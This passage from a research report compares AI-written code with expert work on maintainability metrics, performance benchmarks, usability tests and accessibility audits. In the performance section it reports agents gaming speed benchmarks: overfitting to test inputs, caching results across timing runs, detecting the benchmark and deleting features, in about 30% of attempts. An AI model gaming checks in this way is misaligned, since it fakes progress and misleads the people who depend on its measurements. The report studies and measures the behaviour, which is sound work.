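| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

The increase in output was brief. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. The warnings and complexity remained. (In its discussion, the paper gives 25% for complexity, which conflicts with the 41.6% in its results.)

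The warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, and a project that doubles in size will normally have more of both even if the new code is as good as the old. When He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the code and how fast it was growing, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. So most of the deterioration came from having more code, and a much smaller part might be due to worse code.

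He and colleagues also estimate that projects with rising complexity and more warnings add fewer lines in the following month. But complexity would have to increase about threefold, far more than 42%, to cancel out the extra output from Cursor. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor and then stopped using it. In support of this, the projects that kept editing their Cursor configuration also kept some of the gain in output.

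The comparison estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers were already using, rather than the effect of using AI at all, because developers in both groups may have used other assistants that left no trace. Nearly half of the adopting projects also had files that suggested another AI tool, but the main results held with and without those projects.

Studies of individual AI contributions report similar results. Patel and colleagues list *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a large study of AI-generated code in public projects, among several that report more duplication and more frequent rewriting of code as AI assistants spread. A trend that coincides with the spread of AI is weaker evidence than a comparison with matched projects. These studies also have the same difficulty with size, because an author who commits twice as much code will usually introduce more faults.

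### What code metrics measure

All the large differences so far come from metrics that a program computes from the code. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, applied three common analysis tools to 65,663 short Python programs by 73 language models. Maintainability measures differed most between models, while the tools reported almost no security problems. The following averages are for four of the models on the hardest problems:

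| Model | Findings from Pylint | Cyclomatic complexity | Comment lines | Maintainability Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (High) | 9.6 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 70.0 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 15.1 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 43.0 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 61.9 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 |

Pylint is an analyser that reports style violations, questionable code and errors. The Maintainability Index combines several measurements into one score, and a higher score is supposed to mean more maintainable code. Nemotron's programs score about the same as EXAONE's on the index, but Pylint reports four times as many problems in Nemotron's. The index depends partly on the share of comment lines, which helps explain why the two models that wrote comments score about 70 and the two that wrote none score about 43. Comments can help a maintainer, but an agent could raise its score by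 adding useless ones.

Raw counts of Pylint findings can mislead when programs differ in length. o3's programs averaged 6.4 findings in 12.3 lines of code on easy problems and 9.6 findings in 36.6 lines on hard ones. The count rises by half, but findings per 100 lines fall from 52 to 26. Huang and colleagues also warn that a program may look simple because it is unfinished, so they analysed correct programs separately as well.

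A team can use these profiles to learn a model's habits, such as writing many comments or ignoring naming conventions, and a sudden change in the figures may be worth investigating. But the profiles can't show how much work changing the code later will take, because nobody changed these programs. The programs also solve self-contained programming puzzles, and such solutions rarely have to be changed to meet a new requirement.

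In studies that observed a later change, the metrics were poor predictors. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation (−0.018) with the share of tests passed at the next checkpoint. Its correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.167, compared with 0.502 for the number of lines. Patel and colleagues compared two measures of complexity and two of length in the rewritten functions, and none helped predict which version the next agent would succeed on. Pan and colleagues found no link between the complexity of working code and later failures.

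A high score can also reflect a deliberate choice. Hugging Face's transformers, a popular machine-learning library, was the most verbose of the well-known projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined. Its score of 0.45 was about the same as the average agent's. Much of the duplication comes from keeping a separate implementation for each family of models. This lets a developer change one family without breaking the others, so the duplication that raises the score may make some changes easier.

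### Why the results differ

The most negative results come from proxies, while experiments that measured a later change directly found smaller effects or none. The direct measurements deserve more weight because the proxies predict later success so poorly.

Those experiments cover only one or two later changes, though. A delay of a few minutes per change could go undetected in an experiment and still matter after five years. Pan and colleagues found that the average gap in solving new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, but that average includes code that was already broken.

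The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for bad design. The typical developer's change in Pan and colleagues' study was 17 lines long, about the same as in METR's study of maintainers. In SlopCodeBench, agents designed whole programs and extended them up to seven times. Patel and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). If task size is what matters, agents may do little harm when making small repairs to a well-designed project and much more when designing a new one.

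The volume of code explains much of the Cursor result, and the experiments largely remove differences in volume by giving everyone the same feature to build. Outside an experiment, maintainers have to deal with all the extra code. If AI lets a team write twice as much code of the same quality, maintenance work may increase considerably. Whether that is a loss depends on whether anyone needed the extra features.

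The age of the tools is harder to account for. *Echoes of AI* tested assistants from 2024, and most of the Cursor adoptions came just before or after agents became Cursor's standard mode. The models in Patel and colleagues' study are about a year old, and even the newer models that Pan and colleagues used weren't the most capable of their time. Better agents will probably leave fewer faults for whoever changes the code next. There is less reason to expect better structure, because on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard GPT-6 Sol's code is more eroded than GPT-5.5's.

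Code that is fine for the next agent could still be a burden for a human team, because an agent can read a 240-line function in seconds, while a person may need an hour to understand it. None of these experiments had people extend code that an agent had written on its own. Patel and colleagues considered testing this but decided against it because they would have had to recruit many developers.

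## Performance measured against expert code

Anyone can measure a program's speed directly by timing it, whereas code metrics are poor proxies for the effort of later changes. Performance is therefore the best of the four qualities for testing whether measuring a quality is enough to prevent its neglect. The evidence so far suggests that measurement helps a good deal, provided that it is part of the task.

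### A C compiler built to pass tests

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. He describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

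The tests largely determined what the agents worked on. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended, and nobody assigned the work. While many tests were failing, each agent picked one and fixed the cause. Once 99% of the tests passed, the agents moved on to compiling small open-source projects. Linux was harder to divide among them because every agent ran into the same bug. Carlini therefore used GCC, the standard open-source compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result didn't work, the fault was probably in that selection, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. When new features began to break existing ones, Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

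He did ask for speed, but vaguely. His description called for an "optimizing compiler", and he gave one agent the job of making the compiled programs efficient, but he mentions no speed test that a change had to pass. He reports that the compiler's output with every optimisation on is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. He warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". GCC could have been the reference for speed as easily as for correctness, since a script could have compiled the same program with both compilers and compared the running times.

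Some of the slowness may be due to what the model couldn't do at the time, as well as to a missing test. Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for one piece of start-up code on PC processors, which is a non-functional requirement with an exact limit. The agents' version took over 60 kilobytes and they never got it under the limit, so GCC compiles that piece instead. Carlini also tried hard to fix several of the compiler's weaknesses himself, but didn't fully succeed.

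### How slow the compiled programs are

Outside measurements confirm that the compiled programs are slow, but the size of the slowdown varies widely. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) compiled the database SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 operations. The results were all correct, but the version built with Claude's compiler took two hours and six minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds for GCC without optimisation. A single query accounted for 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total, and without it the run would have taken roughly 10 to 15 times as long as GCC's. A small program with many variables took only 4.2 times as long.

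The blog attributes the slow query to a loop of about a billion steps, each taking several times longer than it should. This is implausible because the GCC version answered the same query in 0.047 seconds, far too little time for a billion steps. More likely, the two versions searched the data in different ways, perhaps because Claude's compiler mistranslated something. If so, the most dramatic figure comes from a functional fault that a test of the query's results can't detect.

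Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is satirical but contains real measurements of eight C programs from a standard processor benchmark suite. When compiled with Claude's C Compiler, the programs lost on average more than 70% of the performance they had with GCC, so they took over three times as long to run. The least affected program lost less than 35%.

According to harshanu.space, Claude's compiler runs the same 15 optimisation steps at every optimisation setting, and its SQLite builds were identical to the last byte. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, reports from a few basic tests that at least one optimisation does nothing, although the compiler contains code for it. Optimisations aren't supposed to change a program's results, so correctness tests don't detect one that does nothing. Someone has to time the compiled program or read its instructions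 to notice.

Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the source code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls the compiler real progress and compares it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He also thinks several design choices "suggest optimization toward passing tests" rather than toward general solutions. He believes AI systems do best when success is measurable, and he lists improving performance as a measurable goal. If he is right, the agents might have written a faster compiler had speed been one of the tests.

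### A rewrite with an old version to match

The Bun project shows what people can check when they have a reference for more than correctness. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated its 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. This took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, merged the result once it passed the existing test suite, which makes over a million checks. He wanted the new version to perform as well as the old one, and he could compare them directly:

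| Measure | Old version | Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after 2,000 builds in one process | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |
| Size of the program on Linux | 88 MB | 70 MB |
| Requests per second, Bun's own web server | 169,600 | 177,700 |
| Time to build a web application | 13.62 s | 13.03 s |
| Median start-up time of Claude Code on Linux | 517 ms | 464 ms |

These figures are weaker evidence about AI than they look. Sumner works at Anthropic and chose the measures. Some of the gains came from later work, such as removing unused data, or from better tools for combining Rust with C++. The agents translated an existing design file by file, so they inherited the decisions that had made the old version fast. The compiler's agents had to make such decisions themselves. Still, the old version made the vague goal of good performance checkable by setting a minimum speed for the new one.

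Sumner also lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one case, the agents had left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests still passed, but real projects hit the limit. The invoice exporter could fail in the same way for a firm with a million invoices.

### Speed as the stated task

Two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, test how well agents can make code faster. Both use past changes in which an expert sped up an open-source library. An agent gets the code from before the change and a script that uses it, and has to make the script run faster without changing what the library does. A program then tests whether the library still works correctly and compares its speed with that of the expert's version.

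Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-FFICIENCY*, score each task by the speedup ratio:

Speedup = running time before the change / running time after it

Speedup ratio = agent's speedup / expert's speedup

Suppose the invoice export takes eight seconds. An expert gets it down to two seconds, a speedup of 4, and an agent gets it down to four seconds, a speedup of 2. The agent's speedup ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert, and a higher ratio means it did better. If the agent's version fails the library's tests, it is scored as though the agent had changed nothing, so the ratio here would be 1/4, or 0.25.

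*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, grades solutions as pass or fail. A solution passes if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed. *GSO* also times solutions on hidden tests with other inputs. The agent in the invoice example would fail, even though it halved the waiting time.

In the first GSO results, every model succeeded on fewer than 5% of the 102 tasks. Scores have risen steeply since then, although Kadam found that the efficiency of models' code did not improve with their general capability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, a collection of results from the benchmark, gives these figures:

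| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% |

The collection doesn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably score higher.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 15 models that Ma and colleagues tested on SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, with an average speedup ratio (the agent's speedup divided by the expert's) of 0.225. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* lists a later score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3, as of June 2026. These averages don't show how an agent typically performs on a task. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, beat the expert on 43% of the tasks.

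The average is low because it is a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the worst results. If an agent has a ratio of 1.5 on nine tasks and 0.02 on a tenth, its ordinary average is 1.35, but its harmonic mean is 10/(9/1.5 + 1/0.02), or about 0.18. An agent gets a ratio of 0.02 if it breaks the library on a task where the expert achieved a speedup of 50.

The choice of average can also change which model looks better. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of the tasks, more often than Claude Opus 4.5, but its overall score was only 0.148. A user might prefer GPT-5.2 if they can discard bad attempts, but Claude if they have to accept every attempt. Even with exact timings for every task, people have to decide what counts as good overall performance.

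### Why one workload is not enough

A speedup also depends on the workload used to measure it. With the timings assumed earlier for the invoice exporter, an agent that replaces the separate name lookups with a single query gets very different results depending on the size of the test:

| Invoices | Separate lookups | Single query | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 ms | 50.2 ms | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 ms | 60 ms | 16.7 |
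| 100,000 | 100,000 ms | 1,050 ms | 95.2 |

A team that saw only the first row would reject the change. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each of its 102 tasks on several workloads, typically six, that vary in the size and kind of data. It repeats each measurement until the result is stable and ignores differences too small to distinguish from random variation. It also measures memory use, because a program can often run faster by using more memory. In one task, the speedup from Claude Sonnet 4.6's solution grew with input size, reaching about 100 times on the largest workloads.

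Three agents produced correct code on 84% to 94% of the SWE-Opt tasks, but measurably changed the running time on only 15% to 18%. The experts' changes did so on 93%. The tasks aren't directly comparable to those in GSO, where recent results look much better. SWE-Opt's agents got a written description instead of a script to speed up, could not see the performance tests, and had at most 50 steps. They could have written their own timing scripts, but were given no measurement to improve. The models were also not the strongest available.

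When agents do have a script to speed up, some write code that is faster on that script but on little else. Ma and colleagues found solutions that relied on the exact shape or type of the data in the test. In one, a function that should apply a calculation to groups of rows returned the table unchanged. Some agents tried to store results from one timing run to use in the next, or to detect when the benchmark was running their code, and the researchers had to add checks against both. In GSO, one agent made a date-formatting function faster only for the default monthly format. The hidden tests exist partly to catch such solutions.

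Epoch AI's *GSO* reproduces the benchmark's instructions, which tell agents not to "overoptimize for just the specific inputs" in the script. The agents did so anyway, so an incomplete request doesn't explain the failure.

In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) estimate how common such shortcuts are. They had GPT-5 compare each solution with the expert's change and the tests, and checked hundreds of its verdicts by hand to refine the method. On average, about 30% of the models' attempts exploited the benchmark, for instance by storing and reusing earlier results or deleting features. In 18% of attempts, the solution exploited the benchmark and still passed the correctness tests, but only 1% to 5% also met the 95% speed threshold. A demanding target measured on varied inputs therefore filters out most shortcuts, because they don't save enough time.

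A speed target does not protect other qualities. In one SWE-fficiency task, an expert made a function in pandas, a data-analysis library, 1.38 times as fast. GPT-5 mini made it 1.98 times as fast, or 1.43 times the expert's speedup. Ma and colleagues cite this solution as an example of how agents' edits are harder to maintain than experts'. That is their judgment, since nobody has tried to change the code later, but the agent's score would be the same whether or not they are right. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of trade-off when an objective rises without limit and omits maintainability.

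### What a measured target leaves open

A measured performance target solves the problem that the C compiler had, because an optimisation that does nothing can pass every correctness test but not a test that requires the program to run faster. Agents also get better at meeting such targets as models improve. But to set a target, a team must first choose a workload and a threshold, and the measurements don't determine either choice.

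GSO's threshold of 95% of the expert's speed is a default that, according to its leaderboard, can serve as "a knob for difficulty". When Claude 4 was first tested on GSO, about 70% of its solutions were correct, but fewer than 5% reached that threshold. The same solutions therefore count as mostly good or almost all bad depending on the threshold. For the invoice exporter, the right threshold would depend on how long the accountant is willing to wait, not on what an expert could achieve.

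The expert's version isn't a natural limit either, because the expert also stopped at some point. In one GSO task, OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote the code for reading an image file so that it read only the essential information instead of unpacking every frame. The expert had made only a simple check, and Shetty and colleagues consider o4-mini's solution fundamentally better. Because of such cases, Ma and colleagues put no ceiling on the speedup ratio. Their benchmark therefore stays useful once agents surpass experts, but no score means that the work is finished.

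Agents usually stop well before they reach the step limit. In SWE-fficiency, agents that fell short of the expert typically stopped after 30 to 50 of the 100 allowed actions. In GSO, when agents could take 200 steps or more, three-quarters of the attempts ended before step 100. Ma and colleagues describe this as satisficing, since the agent accepts the first measurable gain. This behaviour fits poorly with the idea of an optimiser that sacrifices everything else for more speed, and it suggests that effort wasn't the limiting factor here, just as it wasn't in the hidden security tests.

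Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, tested the effect of keeping an agent from stopping so soon. Their program intercepts the finished solution, runs the relevant tests, and measures where the running time still goes. It then sends the results back with a request to continue, for up to five rounds, and keeps the fastest correct version. With GPT-5.1, this raised the share of solutions that matched the expert from 19.6% to 39.2% on GSO, and from 26% to 74% on 100 of the SWE-fficiency tasks. The method also did better than picking the best of five ordinary attempts, and cost less, so the feedback seems to matter more than the extra computing.

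On GSO, the average speedup rose from 2.5 in the first round to 6.4 in the fifth, and a sixth round might have raised it further. In one task, the fourth version was 5.87 times as fast as the original and the fifth was 5.85 times as fast. The fourth might have been a sensible place to stop, but there was no way to tell without trying the fifth. On the SWE-fficiency tasks, the agents rarely reached a fifth round because most of them used up their budget of $5 per task within one or two.

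## Usability tests with people and accessibility audits

To find out whether people can use a program, a team usually has to watch them try. This is hard to avoid under the definition of usability in the international standard ISO 9241-11. In the 1998 wording, which Userfocus reproduces, usability is how far specified users, in a specified setting, can use a product "to achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction". The current edition, from ISO (2018), describes usability as an outcome of use.

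Once a team has named its users, their goals and their setting, it has to decide how many people to test with. Researchers have disagreed about this for more than thirty years, and much of the disagreement is about whether testing has a completion point.

### How many problems five users find

In a usability test, a few people attempt typical tasks, often while saying what they are thinking, and an observer lists the problems they run into. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a formula to the results of five such tests and six reviews by evaluators:

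Share found = 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

Here λ is the chance that one session reveals an average problem, and n is the number of sessions. A problem stays hidden in one session with probability 1 − λ, and in all n sessions with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. The average λ was 0.31, so five users would miss 0.69⁵, or about 16%, of the problems and find 84%. Fifteen would find 99.6%.

Nielsen (2000) turned this into well-known advice in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, but he recommended repeated tests rather than a single test of five people. He advised teams with a budget for fifteen users to run three tests of five and redesign the interface after each, because a fix may not work and may add new problems. Each round therefore tests a somewhat different interface.

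Nielsen and Landauer also proposed a stopping rule based on cost. Suppose an interface has 41 problems, λ is 0.31, finding a problem is worth $15,000 and each session costs $1,000. The fifteenth user would reveal 0.07 new problems on average, worth about $1,060, and the sixteenth would reveal about $730 worth, so the team should stop after fifteen. If finding a problem is worth only $1,000, it should stop after seven. The rule gives a definite stopping point, but that point depends on somebody's estimate of what a problem costs. Reaching it means only that more testing isn't worth the money, and the interface may still not be usable.

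The answer also depends heavily on λ, which ranged from 0.12 for an office suite to 0.58 for a banking system reviewed by specialists. Five sessions would find 47% of the problems in the office suite and 99% in the banking system.

Using an average for λ causes a further error, because some problems are much easier to find than others. Suppose half the problems in the invoice form have a 60% chance of appearing in each session and the other half have a 2% chance. The average is still 0.31, but five users would find only 54% of the problems and fifteen would find 63%. *Sample Size in Usability Studies* (Schmettow, 2012) shows the effect in real data from 17 inspections, which found 88 problems, 41 of them only once. The simple formula predicts that 11 sessions are enough to find 80% of the problems. The estimate rises to 16 after correcting for problems that nobody has found yet, and to 56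 after also accounting for some problems being harder to find than others.

Schmettow suggests adding participants until the estimated share of undiscovered problems falls below a target, such as 20%, rather than adopting 56 as the new rule. This is a kind of completion point, but the team would measure progress against a total it can only estimate. By his model, the 17 inspections had missed another 74 problems, while the simple formula estimated eight.

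### Shoppers who chose their own tasks

In 2001, Jared Spool and Will Schroeder reported that five users were nowhere near enough to test large websites. Perfetti's *Eight is Not Enough* describes a test in which 18 people bought CDs from an online music shop. They met 247 obstacles, and later users kept running into serious new ones. The team estimated that the site had over 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 users.

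Perfetti writes that the first five users found 35% of all problems. This must mean 35% of the 247 problems found, or about 86. If it meant 35% of the estimated 600, only 37 of the 247 would be left for the other 13 users, too few for each to have added more than five, as she says they did. The first five users therefore found about 14% of the estimated total, and all 18 found about 41%. These shares correspond to a λ of roughly 0.03, a tenth of the 1993 average.

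The shoppers' tasks probably explain much of the gap. The shoppers brought their own shopping lists, and no two looked for the same product. Syntagm (2001), a reply from the time, notes that usability tests had traditionally used well-defined tasks. Nielsen limits the formula to comparable users who will use a site in fairly similar ways. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* states the claim more carefully, saying that five users find 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks tested. The two results are compatible under this narrower claim. For example, five accountants may be plenty for testing a monthly invoice export but far too few for testing a whole bookkeeping program.

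### Different teams, different problems

All of these estimates treat the people running the test as interchangeable. Rolf Molich, a usability consultant, checked this in his Comparative Usability Evaluations (CUE), in which separate teams or professionals evaluated the same product independently:

| Study | Product | Evaluators | Problems reported | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUE-1 | Desktop calendar | 4 teams | 162 | All four teams reported just one |
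| CUE-2 | Hotmail | 9 teams | 310 | 75% came from one team only |
| CUE-4 | Hotel website | 17 teams | 340 | 60% came from one team only |
| CUE-9 | Car rental website | 35 professionals | Over 200 | Most professionals shared only a few |

In CUE-4, 61 of the 205 problems that only one team reported were serious or critical. A List Apart argues that Hotmail's owners would have had to hire all nine teams to learn of every serious problem, and a tenth team might well have found more.

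Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the studies. In most of them, teams could choose their own methods, tasks and number of users, and eight of the 17 teams in CUE-4 reviewed the site without testing any users. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 results from CUE and other studies. He measured agreement between two evaluators as the number of problems they both reported, divided by the number of different problems they reported in total. If each lists ten problems and five are the same, agreement is 5/15, or 33%. The median was 27%. When evaluators watched the same participants, Sauro puts it at 59%, although the ten results marked this way in his table have a median nearer 50%.

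So perhaps half of the disagreement disappears when everyone sees the same sessions, but the rest is harder to remove. Molich reports that the 35 professionals in CUE-9 watched the same five recordings but still found mostly different problems and often disagreed about how severe a problem was. Some of this disagreement may come from wording, since only one of the studies Sauro reviewed gave its criteria for treating two descriptions as the same problem.

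Stopping usability tests when new users reveal no new problems is less reliable than it seems, because the team has only run out of problems it would notice with its own tasks. Another team could start the next day and find many more. METR found a similar difficulty in code review, where maintainers asked for changes to patches that their own projects had already merged. Usability tests are still worth running, because a team can improve a form without a complete list of its problems, but finding no problems in one test doesn't prove that the form is finished.

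### The accessibility guidelines as a checklist

A checklist avoids some of this disagreement by specifying in advance what evaluators look for. The best-known one for websites is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the standards body W3C, which covers accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use a site. Since version 2.0, it has consisted of success criteria that a page either meets or fails, such as having text alternatives for images. The criteria come in three levels, from A, the most basic, to AAA. A site that meets all the criteria for a level conforms to it, so this part of usability has a completion point.

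In *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012), Power, Freire and colleagues had 32 blind people attempt tasks on 16 websites, with ten people per site. The participants encountered 1,383 problems, and the WCAG 2.0 checklist covered 50.4% of them.

The largest groups of problems that no criterion covered involved information that wasn't where users expected it, or that they found somewhere unexpected. Together, these groups made up 13.5% of all problems. Another 8.4% occurred even though the site had met the relevant criterion. For example, participants couldn't tell where a link led in 117 cases, and in 41 of these the page met the criterion on describing links. Even if meeting the remaining criteria had solved every problem they cover, full compliance would have removed only 42% of all problems.

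Power and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that didn't. Few sites conformed, so this is only weak evidence that conformance is useless. By the counts in the paper, the four sites that met at least level A and the three that missed it by a single error averaged 59 problems, compared with 108 for the other nine. Sites that broke more criteria also tended to cause more problems per user, with a correlation of 0.54 after the researchers excluded one outlier.

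In a mailing-list discussion archived as WebAIM's *Guidelines are only half of the story* (2012), Andrew Kirkpatrick agreed that the problems were real but objected that not all of them belong in an accessibility standard. A slow page or a broken link also bothers people who can see. Power and colleagues reply that blind users rate such shared problems as significantly more severe than other users do. Both points seem fair. No one can comply with a standard that has no boundary, but any boundary will leave out some people's problems.

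The better argument for checklists is that someone can enforce them. A regulator can hardly penalise a firm because its website is confusing, but can point to an image without a text alternative. The Americans with Disabilities Act and the European Accessibility Act both require accessibility, and developers use WCAG as the reference for meeting them. Many sites also fail on points the checklist covers. In an investigation of 1,000 websites that Power and colleagues cite, only 19% met even the lowest level of the first version of WCAG. In their own study, five in six of the problems WCAG covered occurred where the site hadn't implemented the relevant criterion. These figures are old, but they suggest that enforcing the existing list would have helped blind users a good deal, even without additions.

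The criteria are also hard to apply consistently. Power and colleagues cite an experiment in which 49 evaluators applied WCAG 2.0 to web pages. For half of the criteria, fewer than 80% of them agreed on whether a page had a problem. Experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false alarms. A program gives the same result every time, but it can check only some of the criteria.

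### Audits of websites built by coding agents

Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, used such programs to audit 90 websites built by AI. Three coding agents, running four models in various combinations, built a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts from prompts describing each site's features. A script then filled in forms and opened pages on each finished site, while three audit tools checked the page at each stage. Earlier studies had mostly audited single pages or snippets of code.

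All 90 sites had violations, although 80 of them passed every functional check. On average, 80 elements per site broke a rule. Every site had text with too little contrast against its background. Many of the meal-planning sites also had form fields without proper labels for screen readers.

None of the agents ran an accessibility check on its own work, though nearly half of those whose reasoning the researchers could read mentioned accessibility at some point. More reasoning effort made no significant difference, but the choice of model did. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on average and GPT-5.6-Sol scored lowest.

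Huq and colleagues scored each site by subtracting the average of two percentages from 100. The first is the percentage of elements that break a rule, and the second is the percentage of testable criteria that the site violates at least once. A site with 10% and 14% would score 88, which was also the average score across sites. A high score can hide serious problems, because an unlabelled "Save" button counts as one faulty element, the same as a pale caption.

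AI systems don't necessarily write less accessible code than people. *Human or LLM?* (2025) compared existing websites with versions that language models had recreated. According to Huq and colleagues' summary, this and other earlier studies found that the models' code was slightly more accessible than people's but still broke many accessibility criteria. Prompts that asked for accessibility reduced the violations in those studies but didn't eliminate them.

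Huq and colleagues tested whether guidance would help agents by rebuilding 24 of the sites with each of two "Skills", files of instructions and tools that an agent loads when they seem relevant. One Skill covered accessibility in general, and the other supplied scripts for checking contrast. The researchers edited both so that the agent would use them after building the site, without the user asking.

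| | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accessibility score | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Average functional score | 97.4 | 78.4 | 94.3 |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

The guidance clearly changed the result, but no site became fully accessible. With the general Skill, five of the 24 sites scored lower than before. Some of those drops are probably due to chance, because three runs with identical settings differed by 6.6 points on average, more than the Skill's average benefit of 4.1 points.

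Some repairs created new barriers. Agents added hidden labels for screen readers that left out the words visible on the button, so the button may not respond when a person using voice control says those words.

The loss of functionality is more worrying. With the general Skill, the functional score of the meal planners fell from 93 to 62.5, whereas a one-sentence security reminder barely reduced functionality in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. The meal planners may have lost functionality because the agents changed working pages late in the job and didn't test the features again. The contrast Skill, which mostly led agents to adjust colours, reduced functionality much less.

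### Three blind testers

Few studies test AI-built interfaces with real users. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of the field, finds that researchers rely strongly on WCAG to define accessibility. *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026) calls the accessibility of AI-generated code underexplored. Huq and colleagues included only three users, all of them blind. Each user tried two versions of one site from each project, one built without a Skill and one with the general Skill.

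| Website | Elements the audit flagged, no Skill | Problems per tester, no Skill | Problems per tester, general Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7, 5 | 9, 5, 6 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

The testers reported 38 problems without the Skill and 32 with it. Huq and colleagues take this as support for the audit results, but three testers are too few to establish a difference of that size. Each tester also used both versions of a site, so practice may have affected the counts. The sites came from the highest-scoring quarter for each project, so typical sites would probably have caused more problems.

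The audit and the testers also ranked the sites differently. The audit flagged the most elements in the travel journal, but the testers had little trouble with it. The meal planner caused them by far the most problems. Contrast may be part of the reason, since it accounted for most of the violations across the 90 sites but makes no difference to someone who listens to a page through a screen reader. The contrast Skill raised the average score by 4.5 points, mostly through changes that these testers couldn't have noticed. People with low vision might have noticed them, but the study didn't include any.

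## Attempts to set a completion point for a quality

Accessibility guidelines give one part of usability a completion point by listing what an evaluator has to check. Some engineers think every quality could have a completion point if people quantified it. *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list*, from the Swedish technical university Chalmers, includes the principle that "qualitative" does not mean unquantifiable. It also argues that if the lack of a quality can destroy a project, somebody can measure it at some point, and the only issue is how early.

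A team can write a numerical requirement for security, maintainability, usability or performance that the system clearly meets or fails. It is harder to decide where the number should come from and to tell how much of the quality it covers.

### Gilb's scale, meter and goal

Gilb's *How to Quantify Quality* (2005) describes a notation for such requirements. The Scale defines what to measure and in what unit. The Meter is a practical way to measure it in a real system. The team then marks levels on the scale, such as the past level, the failure level and the Goal. In an interview, *Tom Gilb Q7* (2014), Gilb reduces the method to defining a scale and picking some useful points on it.

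A lecture from Chalmers (2012) applies the notation to the requirement "The system must be easy to learn":

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scale | Time a novice needs to order one item using only the online help |
| Meter | Measurements on 100 novices during interface testing |
| Past | 11 minutes on the old system |
| Must | Under 7 minutes, 80% of the time |
| Plan (the goal) | Under 5 minutes, 80% of the time |
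| Wish | Under 3 minutes, every time |

The lecture also defines a novice as someone with less than six months' experience of web applications. Gilb insists on such details because a number means little unless people know which users, places and times it refers to.

Teams have used the method on real products. The magazine Methods & Tools describes a project in which a task took users 65 minutes. The team set 35 minutes as tolerable and 25 as the goal. It expected a recoding to save 20 minutes, but it saved 38. That brought the time down to 27 minutes, which was tolerable but short of the goal. Without the numbers, the team could only have said that the product had become much easier to use.

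The method works to some extent even for maintainability. For the invoice exporter, the scale could be the hours a developer new to the code needs to make a given change without breaking any tests, and the goal could be four hours for adding a second currency. To apply the meter, the firm would have to pay a few developers to make the change as a trial. But this measures only the effort needed for a change somebody has already thought of, and a firm that expects to need a second currency would probably add it to the product instead of running the trial.

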